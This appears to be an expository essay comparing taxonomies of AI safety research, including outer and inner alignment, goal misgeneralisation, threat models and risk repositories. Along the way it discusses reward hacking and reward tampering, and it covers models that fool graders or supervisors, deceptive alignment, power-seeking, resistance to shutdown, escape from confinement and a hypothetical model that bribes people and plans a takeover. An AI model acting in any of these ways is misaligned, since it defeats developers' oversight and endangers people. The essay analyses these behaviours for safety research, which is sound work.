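| Area in 2022 | Main case in 2021 | Main case in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Attackers can evade systems that detect intruders or malware | An AI system could exploit errors in another model's version of human values |
| Anomaly detection | Operators need warnings, as in nuclear power plants | Early signs of rogue or deceptive AI |
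| Interpretable uncertainty | People must know when to override a model | The same, plus showing doubt about which moral theory is right |
| Trojans (backdoors) | An intruder wearing a certain piece of jewellery could fool a face-recognition lock | Practice at finding AI systems that behave well until they can turn on people |
| Transparency | No separate heading | Uncovering deception |
| Honesty | Gives users an accurate impression of what a model believes | Makes it harder for a model to hide plans against people |
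| Moral decision-making | Clicks and watch time leave out wellbeing | Powerful systems with badly specified goals could cause a catastrophe |
| Automated moral philosophy | Ethical views change, so objectives may need correcting | Mistaken values could become permanent |
| Power-averseness | One example of avoiding an unintended goal | Misaligned systems that seek power could permanently disempower humanity |
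| Cyber defence | AI runs alongside insecure software | Theft could spread dangerous models, and cyberattacks could lead to war between great powers |
| Better decisions by leaders | Leaders make rash choices in a crisis | The same, plus protection against highly persuasive AI |
| Cooperative AI | A possible future area | Groups of AI systems could restrain one that seeks power |

The new headings are transparency, power-averseness and cooperative AI. Honesty moved from monitoring to alignment, and rare events no longer have a separate entry. The shift in justification is partly a change of emphasis, because the 2021 paper's appendix already rated each problem's importance by whether progress on it would reduce "permanent catastrophes".

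The 2022 list also has a stricter entry rule. An area had to suit empirical ML research and avoid *capabilities externalities*, meaning making AI systems more powerful in general. This is why the list includes honesty rather than truthfulness. A truthful model has to be accurate, and improving accuracy improves general abilities, but a model can be honest about false beliefs. Each entry also includes objections to the area. The entry on power-averseness, for instance, includes the objection that no military would want a system that limits its own power.

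### Formal theory and interpretability

Some researchers study agency mathematically, for example by proving when an ideal agent would resist being switched off. These results concern hazards within the AI system, so they would fall under alignment in a hazard analysis. But the scheme excludes most of this work, because Hendrycks and colleagues define their subject as ML research, and *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* leaves out areas that have no empirical ML component yet. Hendrycks and colleagues' paper does cite theoretical results on off switches and power-seeking, but as reasons for experimenters to look for these behaviours. Anyone using the four headings to survey the field could easily miss the theory, because the scheme has no empty category to show the gap.

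Interpretability fits better. In 2021 it was implicit in monitoring, where one suggestion was to predict a model's abilities from its weights alone. The 2022 list includes it under the heading "Transparency" and rates it highest for importance but lowest for tractability, on the grounds that researchers in the area had repeatedly missed their goals. But the list puts honesty research under alignment, and that research includes examining a model's internal representations to find out what it believes. According to a footnote, lie detection would fit best under monitoring, but the authors kept the honesty work together for simplicity.

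### Later changes to the headings

Later teaching materials by the same researchers use the headings inconsistently. The Center for AI Safety's course page, *Introduction to ML Safety*, replaces "Alignment" with "Control", a word that other researchers use for containing a system that may be misaligned. The course page defines "Control" as reducing inherent hazards, and the ML Safety website gives the same definition for "Alignment".

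Proxy gaming has changed category most often. It was classified as an alignment problem in 2021, but the 2022 list called it "not clearly an area in its own right". The course's monitoring material includes a lecture on detecting it. The *Robustness* section of the AI Safety Book and the robustness part of Hendrycks's talk *Surveying Safety Research Directions* both cover faulty proxies.

The Center for AI Safety's textbook, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, no longer uses the four categories as its main division and instead starts from four kinds of risk: malicious use, AI races, organisational failures and rogue AIs. Robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety are now sections of a single chapter, "Single Agent Safety", which corresponds loosely to rogue AIs. The chapter title fits systemic safety poorly, because systemic safety deals with everything around the agent.

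## Outer and inner alignment

The 2018 DeepMind post and Hendrycks and colleagues each include a category for objectives that go wrong. A narrower scheme divides that category by where the wrong goal came from. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the problem *outer alignment* when developers train a system towards the wrong goal, and *inner alignment* when they train it towards the right goal but the resulting system pursues a different one.

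### Three objectives and two gaps

Hubinger and colleagues define an *optimiser* as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Training a neural network is a search of this kind. The learning algorithm, or *base optimiser*, searches for network weights that do well on a *base objective*, such as earning reward. The resulting network need not be an optimiser itself. It may do its job by applying learned rules, just as a bottle cap holds water in because of how a person designed it, without searching for anything. But training could also produce a network that searches through plans and scores them against an objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser* ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta") and its objective the *mesa-objective*.

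Programmers choose the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever produced good results in training. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the programmers' intention and the base objective, and inner alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected organisms for passing on their genes but produced human brains with goals of their own, which can lead people to decide not to have children.

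One of their examples is an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. To see each kind of failure separately, suppose the programmers want the agent to leave by the exit, and the agent is a planner. After training, they put it in a maze with a blue exit, a blue cupboard door that is closer, and a red barrel.

| Training gave a point for reaching | The agent's plans aim at | It goes to | Points | What failed |
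|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exit | The exit | The exit | 1 | Nothing |
| Any door | Any door | The cupboard | 1 | Outer alignment |
| The exit | Anything red | The barrel | 0 | Inner alignment |
| Any door | Anything red | The barrel | 0 | Both |
| Any door | The exit | The exit | 1 | Both, but the errors cancel out |

A better reward would fix the agent that goes to the cupboard. An agent that goes to the barrel despite having the right reward needs training mazes with doors of other colours instead. Similarly, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at a random position in 2% of the training levels made their coin-collecting agent much more likely to pursue it. The last row of the table shows that an agent can behave well without perfect outer and inner alignment.

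### Comparing research proposals

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned this division of a problem into a way of comparing research agendas. Each proposal faces four questions:

- **Outer alignment:** If a model really did try to optimise the training objective, would people like that model?
- **Inner alignment:** How can the training procedure guarantee that the model will try to do so?
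- **Training competitiveness:** Could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford the method without throwing away that lead?
- **Performance competitiveness:** Would the finished system do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do?

Hubinger included the questions about competitiveness because doing nothing would be quite safe but wouldn't help. The four questions work as facets, since every proposal gets an answer to each.

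One proposal, imitative amplification, starts with a person who answers questions with a model's help. Developers train the model to imitate the person and model working together, then repeat the process with the improved model. With unlimited training, the result would behave like an enormous tree of people consulting one another, so outer alignment depends on whether such a tree would be trustworthy. Inner alignment depends on whether the model has learned to imitate or has developed some other goal. Hubinger considers two versions. In one, overseers periodically inspect the model for deception and other dangerous behaviour. In the other, relaxed adversarial training, developers also train the model directly on the overseers' assessment. Hubinger expects both to have the same outer alignment properties, so the choice between them depends mainly on inner alignment.

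Hubinger wrote that most of the literature on individual approaches had focused on outer alignment at the expense of inner alignment. Accordingly, five of the eleven proposals combine a training method with relaxed adversarial training, and three combine one with transparency tools for looking inside the model. On this view, correct feedback may not be enough, so a proposal must also address inner alignment.

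Recent overviews still use the division, often under other names. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes misalignment to "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation". Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback made AI systems' answers more convincing to people but no more accurate. Google DeepMind's 2025 strategy, by Shah and colleagues, names the same two sources but calls the first "specification gaming".

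### Three definitions of an inner failure

Under the original definition, only a mesa-optimiser can be inner misaligned. This definition is hard to apply because a network's behaviour isn't enough to determine whether it is a mesa-optimiser. Langosco and colleagues inferred their coin agent's goal from its movements, but the network could be planning a route or could simply have a habit of moving right. If it is only a habit, the agent has no mesa-objective, and its failure isn't an inner alignment failure in the strict sense.

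*Goal misgeneralisation* is a behavioural alternative. For Langosco and colleagues, it occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new environment and yet acts as though it had a goal. They compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. One is that an agent pursuing some reward function R took it, and the other is that a "device" d, a fixed rule with no goal, produced it:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

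Here η is the weight given in advance to each reward function or device. The failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if reward is low and p_agent is larger than p_device on average. An agent that runs past the coin and dodges every obstacle on the way to the far wall would probably meet this test, while one that jitters on the spot would not.

Shah and colleagues (2022) add that the model must be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little extra tuning would enable it to do the task well. They illustrate this requirement with an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot skilfully and incurred repeated penalties.

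This definition doesn't require an internal search, or even reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave a language model ten examples of sums with two unknowns, in which it had to ask for the missing values. Given "6 + 2", the model asked "What's 6?" They count this as goal misgeneralisation, in which the unintended goal is to ask at least one question before answering. They treat mesa-optimisation as one type of goal misgeneralisation, whereas *The Veto Variable* (2026) presents the two as separate routes to a wrong goal.

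One reason to separate failures of goals from failures of capability is that they can call for opposite remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using a model of the world and a learned measure of reward. A better model of the world would probably make the system more capable, but if the measure of reward is biased, the system would pursue the wrong goal more competently.

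The remaining definition is based on the feedback that developers gave during training. A failure is outer if they rewarded bad behaviour, and inner if all the feedback was good but the model still behaved badly in a new situation. Outsiders often don't know enough about the training data to apply this definition. For example, OpenAI's InstructGPT, a language model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Shah and colleagues speculate that the model had seen few harmful questions in this training and had learned to be informative whatever the question, which would make the failure inner. But the people rating its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the shoplifting advice, which would make the failure outer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings had been inconsistent, and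 Shah and colleagues left the case open.

### One case, several labels

Suppose a company trains a model to write changes to its software. Programmers check each change and merge only the useful ones, never making a mistake, and the model gets a reward for every merge. After release, the model bribes people to merge useless changes. Researchers examine the network and find that it searches for plans that lead to as many merges as possible.

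| Definition | Finding | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Internal search | The model searches for merges, which is what training rewarded | Outer |
| Behaviour | The model could write useful code but competently pursues merges | Inner |
| Training feedback, judging outputs only | Programmers rewarded only useful code | Inner |
| Training feedback, judging outputs and reasons | Programmers rewarded useful code that the model wrote for the wrong reason | Outer |

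Applying the first definition requires looking inside the network. Even then, the label depends on how one describes the base objective. If the objective was approval by a programmer under normal conditions, rather than any merge at all, then the model's goal differs from it and the failure becomes a failure of inner alignment.

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2022 paper, put a more extreme version of this case to more than ten full-time alignment researchers and described the results in *Pop quiz* (2023). In his first scenario, the model builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging useless changes. A majority called this outer misalignment. In his second scenario, the model also knew during training that it was being trained, and it wrote useful code as a trick while already planning to take over the world. Almost everyone called this inner misalignment.

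Shah points out that the second scenario is the first with more information. If the fuller description is clearly an inner failure, the shorter one can't be clearly an outer failure, so the researchers' intuitions are inconsistent. He then argues that more careful definitions don't solve the problem. Comparing objectives requires knowing what reward the developers *would* have given in situations that never came up. Judging the training feedback requires a standard for good feedback, and changing the standard can change the label. Looking for the main cause assumes that there is one. He concludes that people should stop sorting failures this way, apart from clear cases such as the boat that circled for points and the coin agent. He thinks the distinction is still useful for structuring a plan, in which developers decide what counts as good feedback, build a process that provides it, and then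 look for new situations in which the model would still act badly.

The quiz is weak evidence by itself because it was small and informal, and Shah notes that people changed their minds quickly on further discussion. One commenter defended the first answer as a judgement of probability, since an outer failure seemed more likely before the extra detail was given. Another commenter's stronger reply is that the distinction works well whenever rewards depend only on a model's behaviour. The test is then whether the model was ever rewarded for doing something its programmers didn't want. It wasn't in either scenario, so both failures are inner. Shah agrees that this definition is consistent but doubts its usefulness, because most real failures will be mixtures. For instance, the definition doesn't settle whether 3 wrong ratings in 10,000 are enough to make a failure outer.

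*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* proposes that developers state in advance which requirements the reward must meet and which the training process must meet. This would settle disputes within one project, but two projects could still label the same failure differently.

### Ngo's alternatives

Richard Ngo (2022), in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, keeps the distinction but defines it in several ways for different purposes. The simplest version uses the original reward function to score a competent model's bad behaviour in a new environment. The failure is outer if the reward is high and inner if it is low. Ngo concedes that this test stops working when the new environment is very different, because there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward function to it.

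A causal version of the distinction avoids the difficulty by classifying failures according to how much the developers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the misbehaviour. If correcting a few examples would have been enough, the failure is outer. If the model's *inductive biases*, its built-in tendencies to generalise one way rather than another, were so strong that hardly any change would have worked, it is inner. Failures can also fall between these extremes, so this version suits mixed cases better. It doesn't fully answer Shah's objection about causes, since rewards and inductive biases both contribute to everything a model does, and Ngo calls the result only a rough, intuitive classification.

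Ngo's preferred version of the distinction concerns goals inside the network, which he defines as stored representations of outcomes that correlate strongly with how the network values those outcomes. This definition is looser than one that requires an explicit search. A more speculative version concerns models that keep learning after release, and whether better feedback could change their goals before they caused a catastrophe.

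None of these versions has an obvious place for *reward tampering*, in which a system interferes with the mechanism that delivers its reward. Ngo puts it in a third category, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats it as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. One reader of Ngo's post complained that the versions were too abstract to follow without worked examples, and the post does leave much of the sorting to the reader's judgement.

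### Turner's objection to the plan

Shah wants to keep the pair as the outline of a plan, but Alex Turner objects to the plan itself. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Turner argues against the strategy of writing an objective that captures what people want, training a model with it, and getting the model to care only about that objective.

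Turner's case against the first step uses the example of a model that is supposed to make diamonds. If the model's goal is a high estimate from a grader of how many diamonds a plan will produce, that is a different goal from making diamonds, and the model will look for plans that fool the grader. Turner is 95% confident that such plans exist for any grader. Developers would therefore need a grader that a superintelligent system couldn't fool, which he considers harder than alignment.

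Turner disputes the second step, arguing that rewards shape a model as a chisel shapes a statue, so a reward need not match the trainer's goal any more than a chisel must look like the statue. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws.

Turner cites humans as evidence against the third step. Human brains have reward circuitry, but a soldier who throws himself on a grenade isn't maximising its output. Turner infers that human values have only ever arisen through inner alignment failures, as the outer/inner framing defines them. He estimates that this provides about one bit of evidence against the framing, enough to move someone from even odds to a one-in-three chance.

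Some of the people whose views Turner discusses replied to him. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who describes the pair as a two-step plan, told him that the reward only has to track human wishes closely enough, in situations the model can reach, that the model can't predict where the two differ. Hubinger gave Turner a looser definition, under which a reward for collecting gold coins is good enough if it produces a model that cares about gold coins, even if a clever trick could fool the person handing out rewards. Turner says he disagrees less with this version. The diamond example has much less force against it, because the model's goal is the coins rather than the grader's verdict.

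Feedback would still matter if the plan were dropped. A trainer who rewards a model for hiding its mistakes is still shaping it, but badly. Turner's objection is therefore strongest against proposals that depend on a grader that cannot be fooled. He limits the objection himself, accepting that it is sensible to reward a program for winning at chess.

### Training stories

Hubinger has since called it "our biggest mistake" to presume that a safe model must optimise a well-chosen training objective. He instead proposes the *training story*, which Turner quotes with approval. It combines a *training goal*, which describes how the desired model would work inside, with a *training rationale*, which explains why training would produce that model and not another. Outer and inner alignment are a special case in which the goal is a model that optimises the training objective.

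The change matters for language models. Developers train them to predict text, but few people hope for a model whose ultimate aim is to minimise its prediction errors. Under the original pair, a model that predicts text without this aim looks like a failure of inner alignment or falls outside the scheme. In a training story, it may be what the developers wanted. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses the framework for such models. It also redefines Hubinger's two kinds of competitiveness as how hard the rationale is to carry out and how capable the intended model would be.

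Under training stories, failures can still be divided into two kinds, since either the goal or the rationale can be wrong. But training stories put less pressure on developers to admit a problem. A philosopher can usually find a difference between a written reward function and human values, while flaws in a story about the model developers hope to get are easier to gloss over.

### Emergent misalignment as a test

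Recent experiments on emergent misalignment, where bad behaviour spreads beyond the training task, are difficult to classify as outer or inner failures because they involve both faulty feedback and surprising generalisation. Some begin with reward hacking. According to *emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models to game harmless tasks such as writing poetry, and the models then produced fantasies about establishing dictatorships. The gaming is an outer failure because the developers rewarded it, but they didn't reward the fantasies, so those look like an inner failure.

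*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that misalignment rose in training runs where models learned to hack their rewards, but not in runs where they never learned to. When the training prompts presented hacking as acceptable, however, models that hacked scored about as well on alignment as models that had never learned to. By Ngo's causal test, the broad misalignment is an outer failure, because not rewarding hacks would have prevented it. Yet changing only the prompts also largely prevented it, even though the models still earned rewards for hacking, which suggests an inner failure in how they generalised. Both explanations are right, and neither is obviously the main cause. In an earlier experiment, models that had learned to flatter users occasionally went on to tamper with their own reward. Google DeepMind's strategy similarly attributes this to a combination of specification gaming and goal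 misgeneralisation.

Narrow fine-tuning, in which developers continue training a finished model on a small set of examples, raises further problems. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, so the effect is less widespread than the first demonstrations suggested. The misalignment appeared late, after the models had nearly mastered the narrow task. In the medical experiments, stopping early prevented untruthfulness from spreading in 67% of cases. The training examples were equally bad before and after that point, so the amount of training matters as well as the quality of the feedback.

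The starting model also affects the result of fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict detailed alignment scores after fine-tuning from the model's internal activity beforehand. Under the outer/inner distinction, this would be attributed to inductive biases. But those biases come partly from earlier training, which had its own objective and data, so a single base objective poorly describes a model trained in several stages.

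Some of these models may not have acquired a goal at all. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports earlier findings that misalignment scores shift substantially with the choice of judge and don't separate misalignment from a general loss of capability. The behavioural definition requires competence, so a model that has only become worse at answering questions has neither an outer nor an inner failure. The distinction between outer and inner alignment is still useful for breaking these experiments into steps, but it doesn't provide a single label for the whole phenomenon.

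### Work that fits on neither side

Like the triad, outer and inner alignment are defined by what developers intend, so they cover little research on preventing misuse. The exception is when developers intend a model to refuse harmful requests and it doesn't, as when InstructGPT gave advice on shoplifting.

The division into outer and inner alignment also largely leaves out monitoring. In Hubinger's proposals, inspecting a model contributes to inner alignment because developers can fix or discard a model that fails. A monitor that blocks a released model's harmful actions doesn't change the model's goals, so it improves neither outer nor inner alignment, though it might prevent a disaster that misalignment would otherwise cause.

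Most evaluation work also fits poorly into the division between outer and inner alignment. For example, tests of whether a model *can* copy itself to another computer are useful whatever the model's goals are. Studies of learned preferences fit much better, and Brown and Young's maze experiments clearly belong to inner alignment under the behavioural definition.

Interpretability can belong to either inner or outer alignment. Researchers who examine a finished model for signs of deception are usually working on inner alignment. If developers used the same technique during training to reward good reasons as well as good behaviour, it would become part of the feedback, and thus of outer alignment. Ngo welcomes this kind of move, because an inner failure is easier to fix when developers can trace it to a missing penalty.

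## Sorting by threat model

A threat-model scheme starts from a harm that someone wants to prevent, whereas the outer/inner distinction is based on where in the training process a goal went wrong. The scheme's designer works out how an AI system could bring the harm about, then files each piece of research under the route it would block. Research on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) might go under terrorists using a chatbot to build a weapon. Research on lie detection might go under an AI system that hides its plans.

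*The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, a set of slides by Shah, splits a threat model into a *development model*, which describes how people come to build powerful AI, and a *risk model*, which describes how that AI then leads to an existential catastrophe. Both affect where a paper belongs. For example, a method for inspecting neural networks won't help prevent a catastrophe if powerful AI turns out not to use them.

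### Whose intent is bad

In Google DeepMind's 2025 strategy, Shah and colleagues separate their four areas of risk mainly by asking which actor, if any, has bad intentions:

- **Misuse.** The user is the adversary, and deliberately gets an AI system to do harm that its developer doesn't want. A hacker might use it to attack a power station.
- **Misalignment.** The AI system is the adversary, and knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. It might give convincing answers that it knows are wrong.
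- **Mistakes.** There is no adversary. A system running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks.** The harm comes from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact. Changing one person's behaviour or one system wouldn't have prevented it.

The scheme sorts by intent because defences against bad people differ from defences against bad AI systems, so separating the two also separates much of the research. "Loss of control" therefore has no category of its own. If someone deliberately sets an AI system loose, Shah and colleagues treat it as misuse, because they expect the defences to resemble those against terrorists. If a system escapes control against everyone's wishes, they treat it as misalignment, and if people gradually hand over their decisions to AI, they treat it as a structural risk.

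The boundary between misalignment and mistakes depends on what an AI system "knows", a word Shah and colleagues define broadly. A system counts as knowing the reason for a harmful output if the reason lies in the model or its training, even if the model couldn't state it. A lending model that marks down applicants from a minority group is therefore misaligned, since some part of it responds to group membership. A model that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has only made a mistake, because nobody told it about the funeral. This rule is usable, but it no longer tracks intent. Few people would call the lending model an adversary, yet research on statistical bias falls into the same category as research on AI systems that scheme.

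The strategy focuses on misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to handle most mistakes. They leave out structural risks because each tends to need its own response, often a new norm or institution that an AI developer can't provide.

### Where the research goes

The strategy's research areas fit the first three kinds of risk roughly as follows:

| Research | Misuse | Misalignment | Mistakes |
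|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Could the model help an attacker? | Could the model do severe harm if it tried? | |
| Refusal training and jailbreak resistance | Makes harmful requests fail | | |
| Protecting model weights | Stops thieves from removing safeguards | | |
| Amplified oversight (using AI to help people judge AI outputs) | | Improves the feedback used in training | |
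| Monitoring | Watches users | Watches the AI system | |
| Access limits | Restrict who can use the model | Restrict what the model can reach | |
| Interpretability | Helps to detect harmful requests | Could expose a model that only appears aligned | |
| Checking actions before they take effect | | | Blocks unsafe actions |

A column for structural risks would be almost empty. Shah and colleagues note only that some of the work on other risks would also help with these. For example, if developers could train a model towards any chosen target, regulators could require a particular target.

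Half of the rows have entries under both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues call interpretability an "enabler", along with uncertainty estimation and safer design patterns, instead of assigning it to an area, but they describe monitoring once for each adversary.

Richard Ngo thinks this overlap is a reason to abandon the division. In a talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, he argues that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mean giving it a goal to pursue by itself, and what happens next will look much the same as if the system had chosen the goal. He pairs up research problems from the two sides. Looking for a deceptively aligned model resembles looking for a backdoor, since in both cases some unknown input makes the model's behaviour change radically. Secret messages between AI systems resemble jailbreaks, since both are inputs that lead a model to do something bad.

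Ngo would instead sort threats by *misaligned coalitions*, groups of people and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately, regardless of who leads them. These range from terrorist cells to large organisations. He thinks a coalition's size matters more than the distinction between misuse and misalignment, because small groups are dangerous when AI is widely available and large ones when it is concentrated.

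Ngo's pairs are convincing for detection and monitoring, but less so for the rows of the table with a single entry. Vetting users does nothing about a model with bad goals of its own, and better oversight in training does little about a thief who can retrain the stolen model. Ngo presented the talk as a provocation and said he had no clear classification of coalitions to offer.

### Causes and paths

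*Clarifying AI X-risk* (Kenton, Shah and colleagues, November 2022) divides misalignment more finely. The post, part of the collection *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*, reviews published accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe and sorts them by technical cause and by path to catastrophe. The cause is specification gaming (the developers gave bad feedback in training), goal misgeneralisation, or both. The path is either an AI system that seeks power in pursuit of its unintended goal, or complicated interactions among many systems that people depend on and can't easily stop.

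Combining causes with paths describes each threat more precisely, but most defences apply to more than one combination. Better feedback helps against specification gaming whichever path follows, and containing a power-seeking system helps regardless of why it seeks power. Brown and Young's maze experiments can be classified by cause, as goal misgeneralisation, but not by path, because the agents were looking for coloured shapes and had no opportunity to seek power.

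One threat can also have several necessary causes. According to Shah and colleagues, deceptive alignment requires specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and improved capabilities. Research on either feedback or generalisation might therefore prevent it, and a planner could reasonably list both.

*Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, written during an internship at EffiSciences, calls the classification inadequate because some of its threat models need finer distinctions among technical causes. Mixed cases are hard to label as outer or inner failures, which supports this criticism.

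### Thirteen core problems

David "davidad" Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023) lists 13 problems and explains how his own project, Safeguarded AI, would address each one if it proved feasible. The project would have powerful AI propose plans inside a sealed computer system, and would release a plan only with a formal proof that it met agreed safety requirements.

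Arb Research, which produced the 2025 shallow review, used the problems as tags for its agendas, alongside a main tree that sorts them largely by technique. Each tag is a best guess at which problems an agenda would affect if it succeeded. The review's page of "orthodox problems" gives these totals:

| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may generalise wrongly | 29 |
| A superintelligent system could fool its human supervisors | 26 |
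| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligent system could hack the software supervising it | 13 |
| Agents tend to seek power and self-preservation whatever their final goals | 8 |
| A confined system might find a way out | 8 |
| Corrigibility goes against an agent's incentives | 6 |
| The effort to prevent a catastrophe should be fair to everyone | 4 |
| People may be unable to bargain over values with superintelligent systems | 3 |
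| Humanlike minds aren't necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe system first | 3 |
| Preventing a catastrophe may itself require dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| The plans needed may be too complex for people to understand | 0 |

The table has 128 tags in total for roughly 70 agendas, and the top three problems account for 79 of the tags, or 62%. Problems at the bottom of the table are not necessarily neglected. The problem of overly complex plans has a total of zero, but Dalrymple's list contains an answer to it, which is that people should check the safety requirements and leave a computer to check that the plan meets them. By his account, the total should be at least 1, but the review includes his work under "Guaranteed-Safe AI" and tags that agenda with five other problems, not this one.

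Other totals are low because Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety excludes policy. For example, Dalrymple proposes a worldwide limit on computing power, enforced by monitoring, to address the danger that someone else deploys an unsafe system first. The review would not list people working on such a limit. A reader of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) similarly commented that their own work on collective intelligence was "not really" technical AI safety but was aimed directly at this danger and at the problem about fairness.

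The total for corrigibility is the hardest to interpret. Six agendas have the tag, but there is some evidence that the subject is neglected. Max Harms, a researcher who proposes training an AI system to have corrigibility as its only goal, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that effectively nobody was working on corrigibility full time. Both can be true, because an agenda can have the tag without corrigibility being its main focus. At least two of the six are broad programmes on human values and institutions, and each has four other tags.

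There is also evidence that the problem statement fits current research badly. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* used the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to argue that the mathematical problem behind it hardly mattered for how agents built on language models behave. *Simplifying Corrigibility* disputes the wording, arguing that only overcoming resistance to shutdown goes against an agent's incentives, whereas designers could express caution as a simple preference for outcomes that are easy to reverse. Experimenters test whether models resist shutdown, but the 2025 review puts such tests in its residual category for evaluations.

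The 6 therefore probably reflects both neglect and a poor fit. Few people seem to work on the problem as Dalrymple worded it, and some related experiments go by other names. Before calling a problem neglected, a funder would need to ask what progress on it would look like and search for that work elsewhere in the field.

A high total can also mislead. Dalrymple would solve the hacking problem by proving mathematically that the computer system around the AI is secure. The 13 agendas with this tag include using weak models to supervise strong ones, reading a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, and studying groups of AI agents with game theory. These might help, but none is an attempt to build unhackable software. The review also leaves out secure data centres and automated cybersecurity, where much of the most direct work would be.

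### Risks are not research

Many published lists sort the risks themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has three categories containing eight risks:

- **Malicious use:** AI-generated content and crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons
- **Malfunctions:** unreliability and loss of control
- **Systemic risks:** effects on jobs and on human autonomy

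These categories resemble DeepMind's areas, except that "malfunctions" combines mistakes with misalignment. But Bengio and colleagues don't use them to sort research. They discuss safeguards in a separate chapter, with its own headings for technical safeguards, openly released models and society's resilience. In 2026 they also narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping privacy, bias, copyright and environmental effects. If they had sorted research by risk category, work on privacy would have lost its place within a year, even though the work itself hadn't changed.

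François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, observe that risk taxonomies often cover the domain of a risk, its causes and who is accountable, or its consequences. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues launched in 2024, has one taxonomy for causes and another for domains. Its first version collected 777 risks from 43 earlier frameworks. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment, with an "other" option for each. The domain taxonomy has seven headings:

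1. discrimination and toxicity
2. privacy and security
3. misinformation
4. malicious actors and misuse
5. human–computer interaction
6. socioeconomic and environmental harms
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

The first two causal questions roughly reproduce DeepMind's scheme. Intentional harm by a human is misuse, intentional harm by an AI system is misalignment, and unintentional harm by an AI system is a mistake. The questions also allow for unintentional harm by a human, which DeepMind's areas lack and which would cover the Uber operator who was looking at a phone. Structural risks are harder to place because they have no single cause.

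Both taxonomies classify risks, so using either to classify research requires an extra rule for assigning papers to risks. Suppose an AI system learns the wrong goal in training and causes harm after release. The repository would classify the risk as arising after deployment, but the most useful research might concern training. Some risks also share a name with a research topic, such as "lack of transparency or interpretability" in the domain taxonomy. Like a lack of assurance in the 2018 triad, opacity mostly makes other failures harder to notice. Counting the papers under that heading would therefore be a poor way to learn which harms interpretability might prevent.

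### One technique, several threats

The main difficulty in sorting research by threat is that a general method can address several threats. Suppose 30 researchers work on safety: 10 on jailbreaks (misuse), 10 on amplified oversight (misalignment) and 10 on systems that can monitor both users and models. Counting the monitoring group under both threats gives each threat 20 people, for a total of 40. Leaving the group out gives each 10 and omits a third of the researchers. Splitting it gives each 15 and the right total, but understates how many people do work that helps with each threat.

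An agenda in the shallow reviews can count towards several problems or none. The 2025 edition counts Guaranteed-Safe AI towards five. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimated that more than 100 full-time workers were developing capability and safety evaluations, but it listed the problems this work might help with as "none; a barometer for risk". Adding up the workers under each problem would therefore have left out all of these people.

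One reply is that nobody should add up the columns. A planner needs to know which techniques apply to which threats, and a matrix shows this without forcing monitoring into a single category. The reader who commented on the 2024 review asked for such a table, with the core problems along one side. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) goes into more detail, breaking scenarios into causal steps so that people can design safeguards for each step.

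Sorting by threat model seems right for planning, and a matrix can show gaps that a list of techniques can't. At a 2024 meeting in San Francisco, participants matched harms to technical interventions to find missing safety tools. François and colleagues report gaps including weak defences for AI agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads.

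Most empty cells in a matrix are uninformative. A grid of 70 agendas and 13 problems has 910 cells, and the 2025 tags fill 128 of them, about 14%. A technique for adjusting a model's internal activity, for example, can't be expected to also make international negotiations fair. An empty problem column is more informative, provided that the problem is within the survey's scope and the tags are right. A filled cell is less reassuring than it looks, because the tags show which problems an agenda would address if it succeeded, but not how likely it is to succeed.

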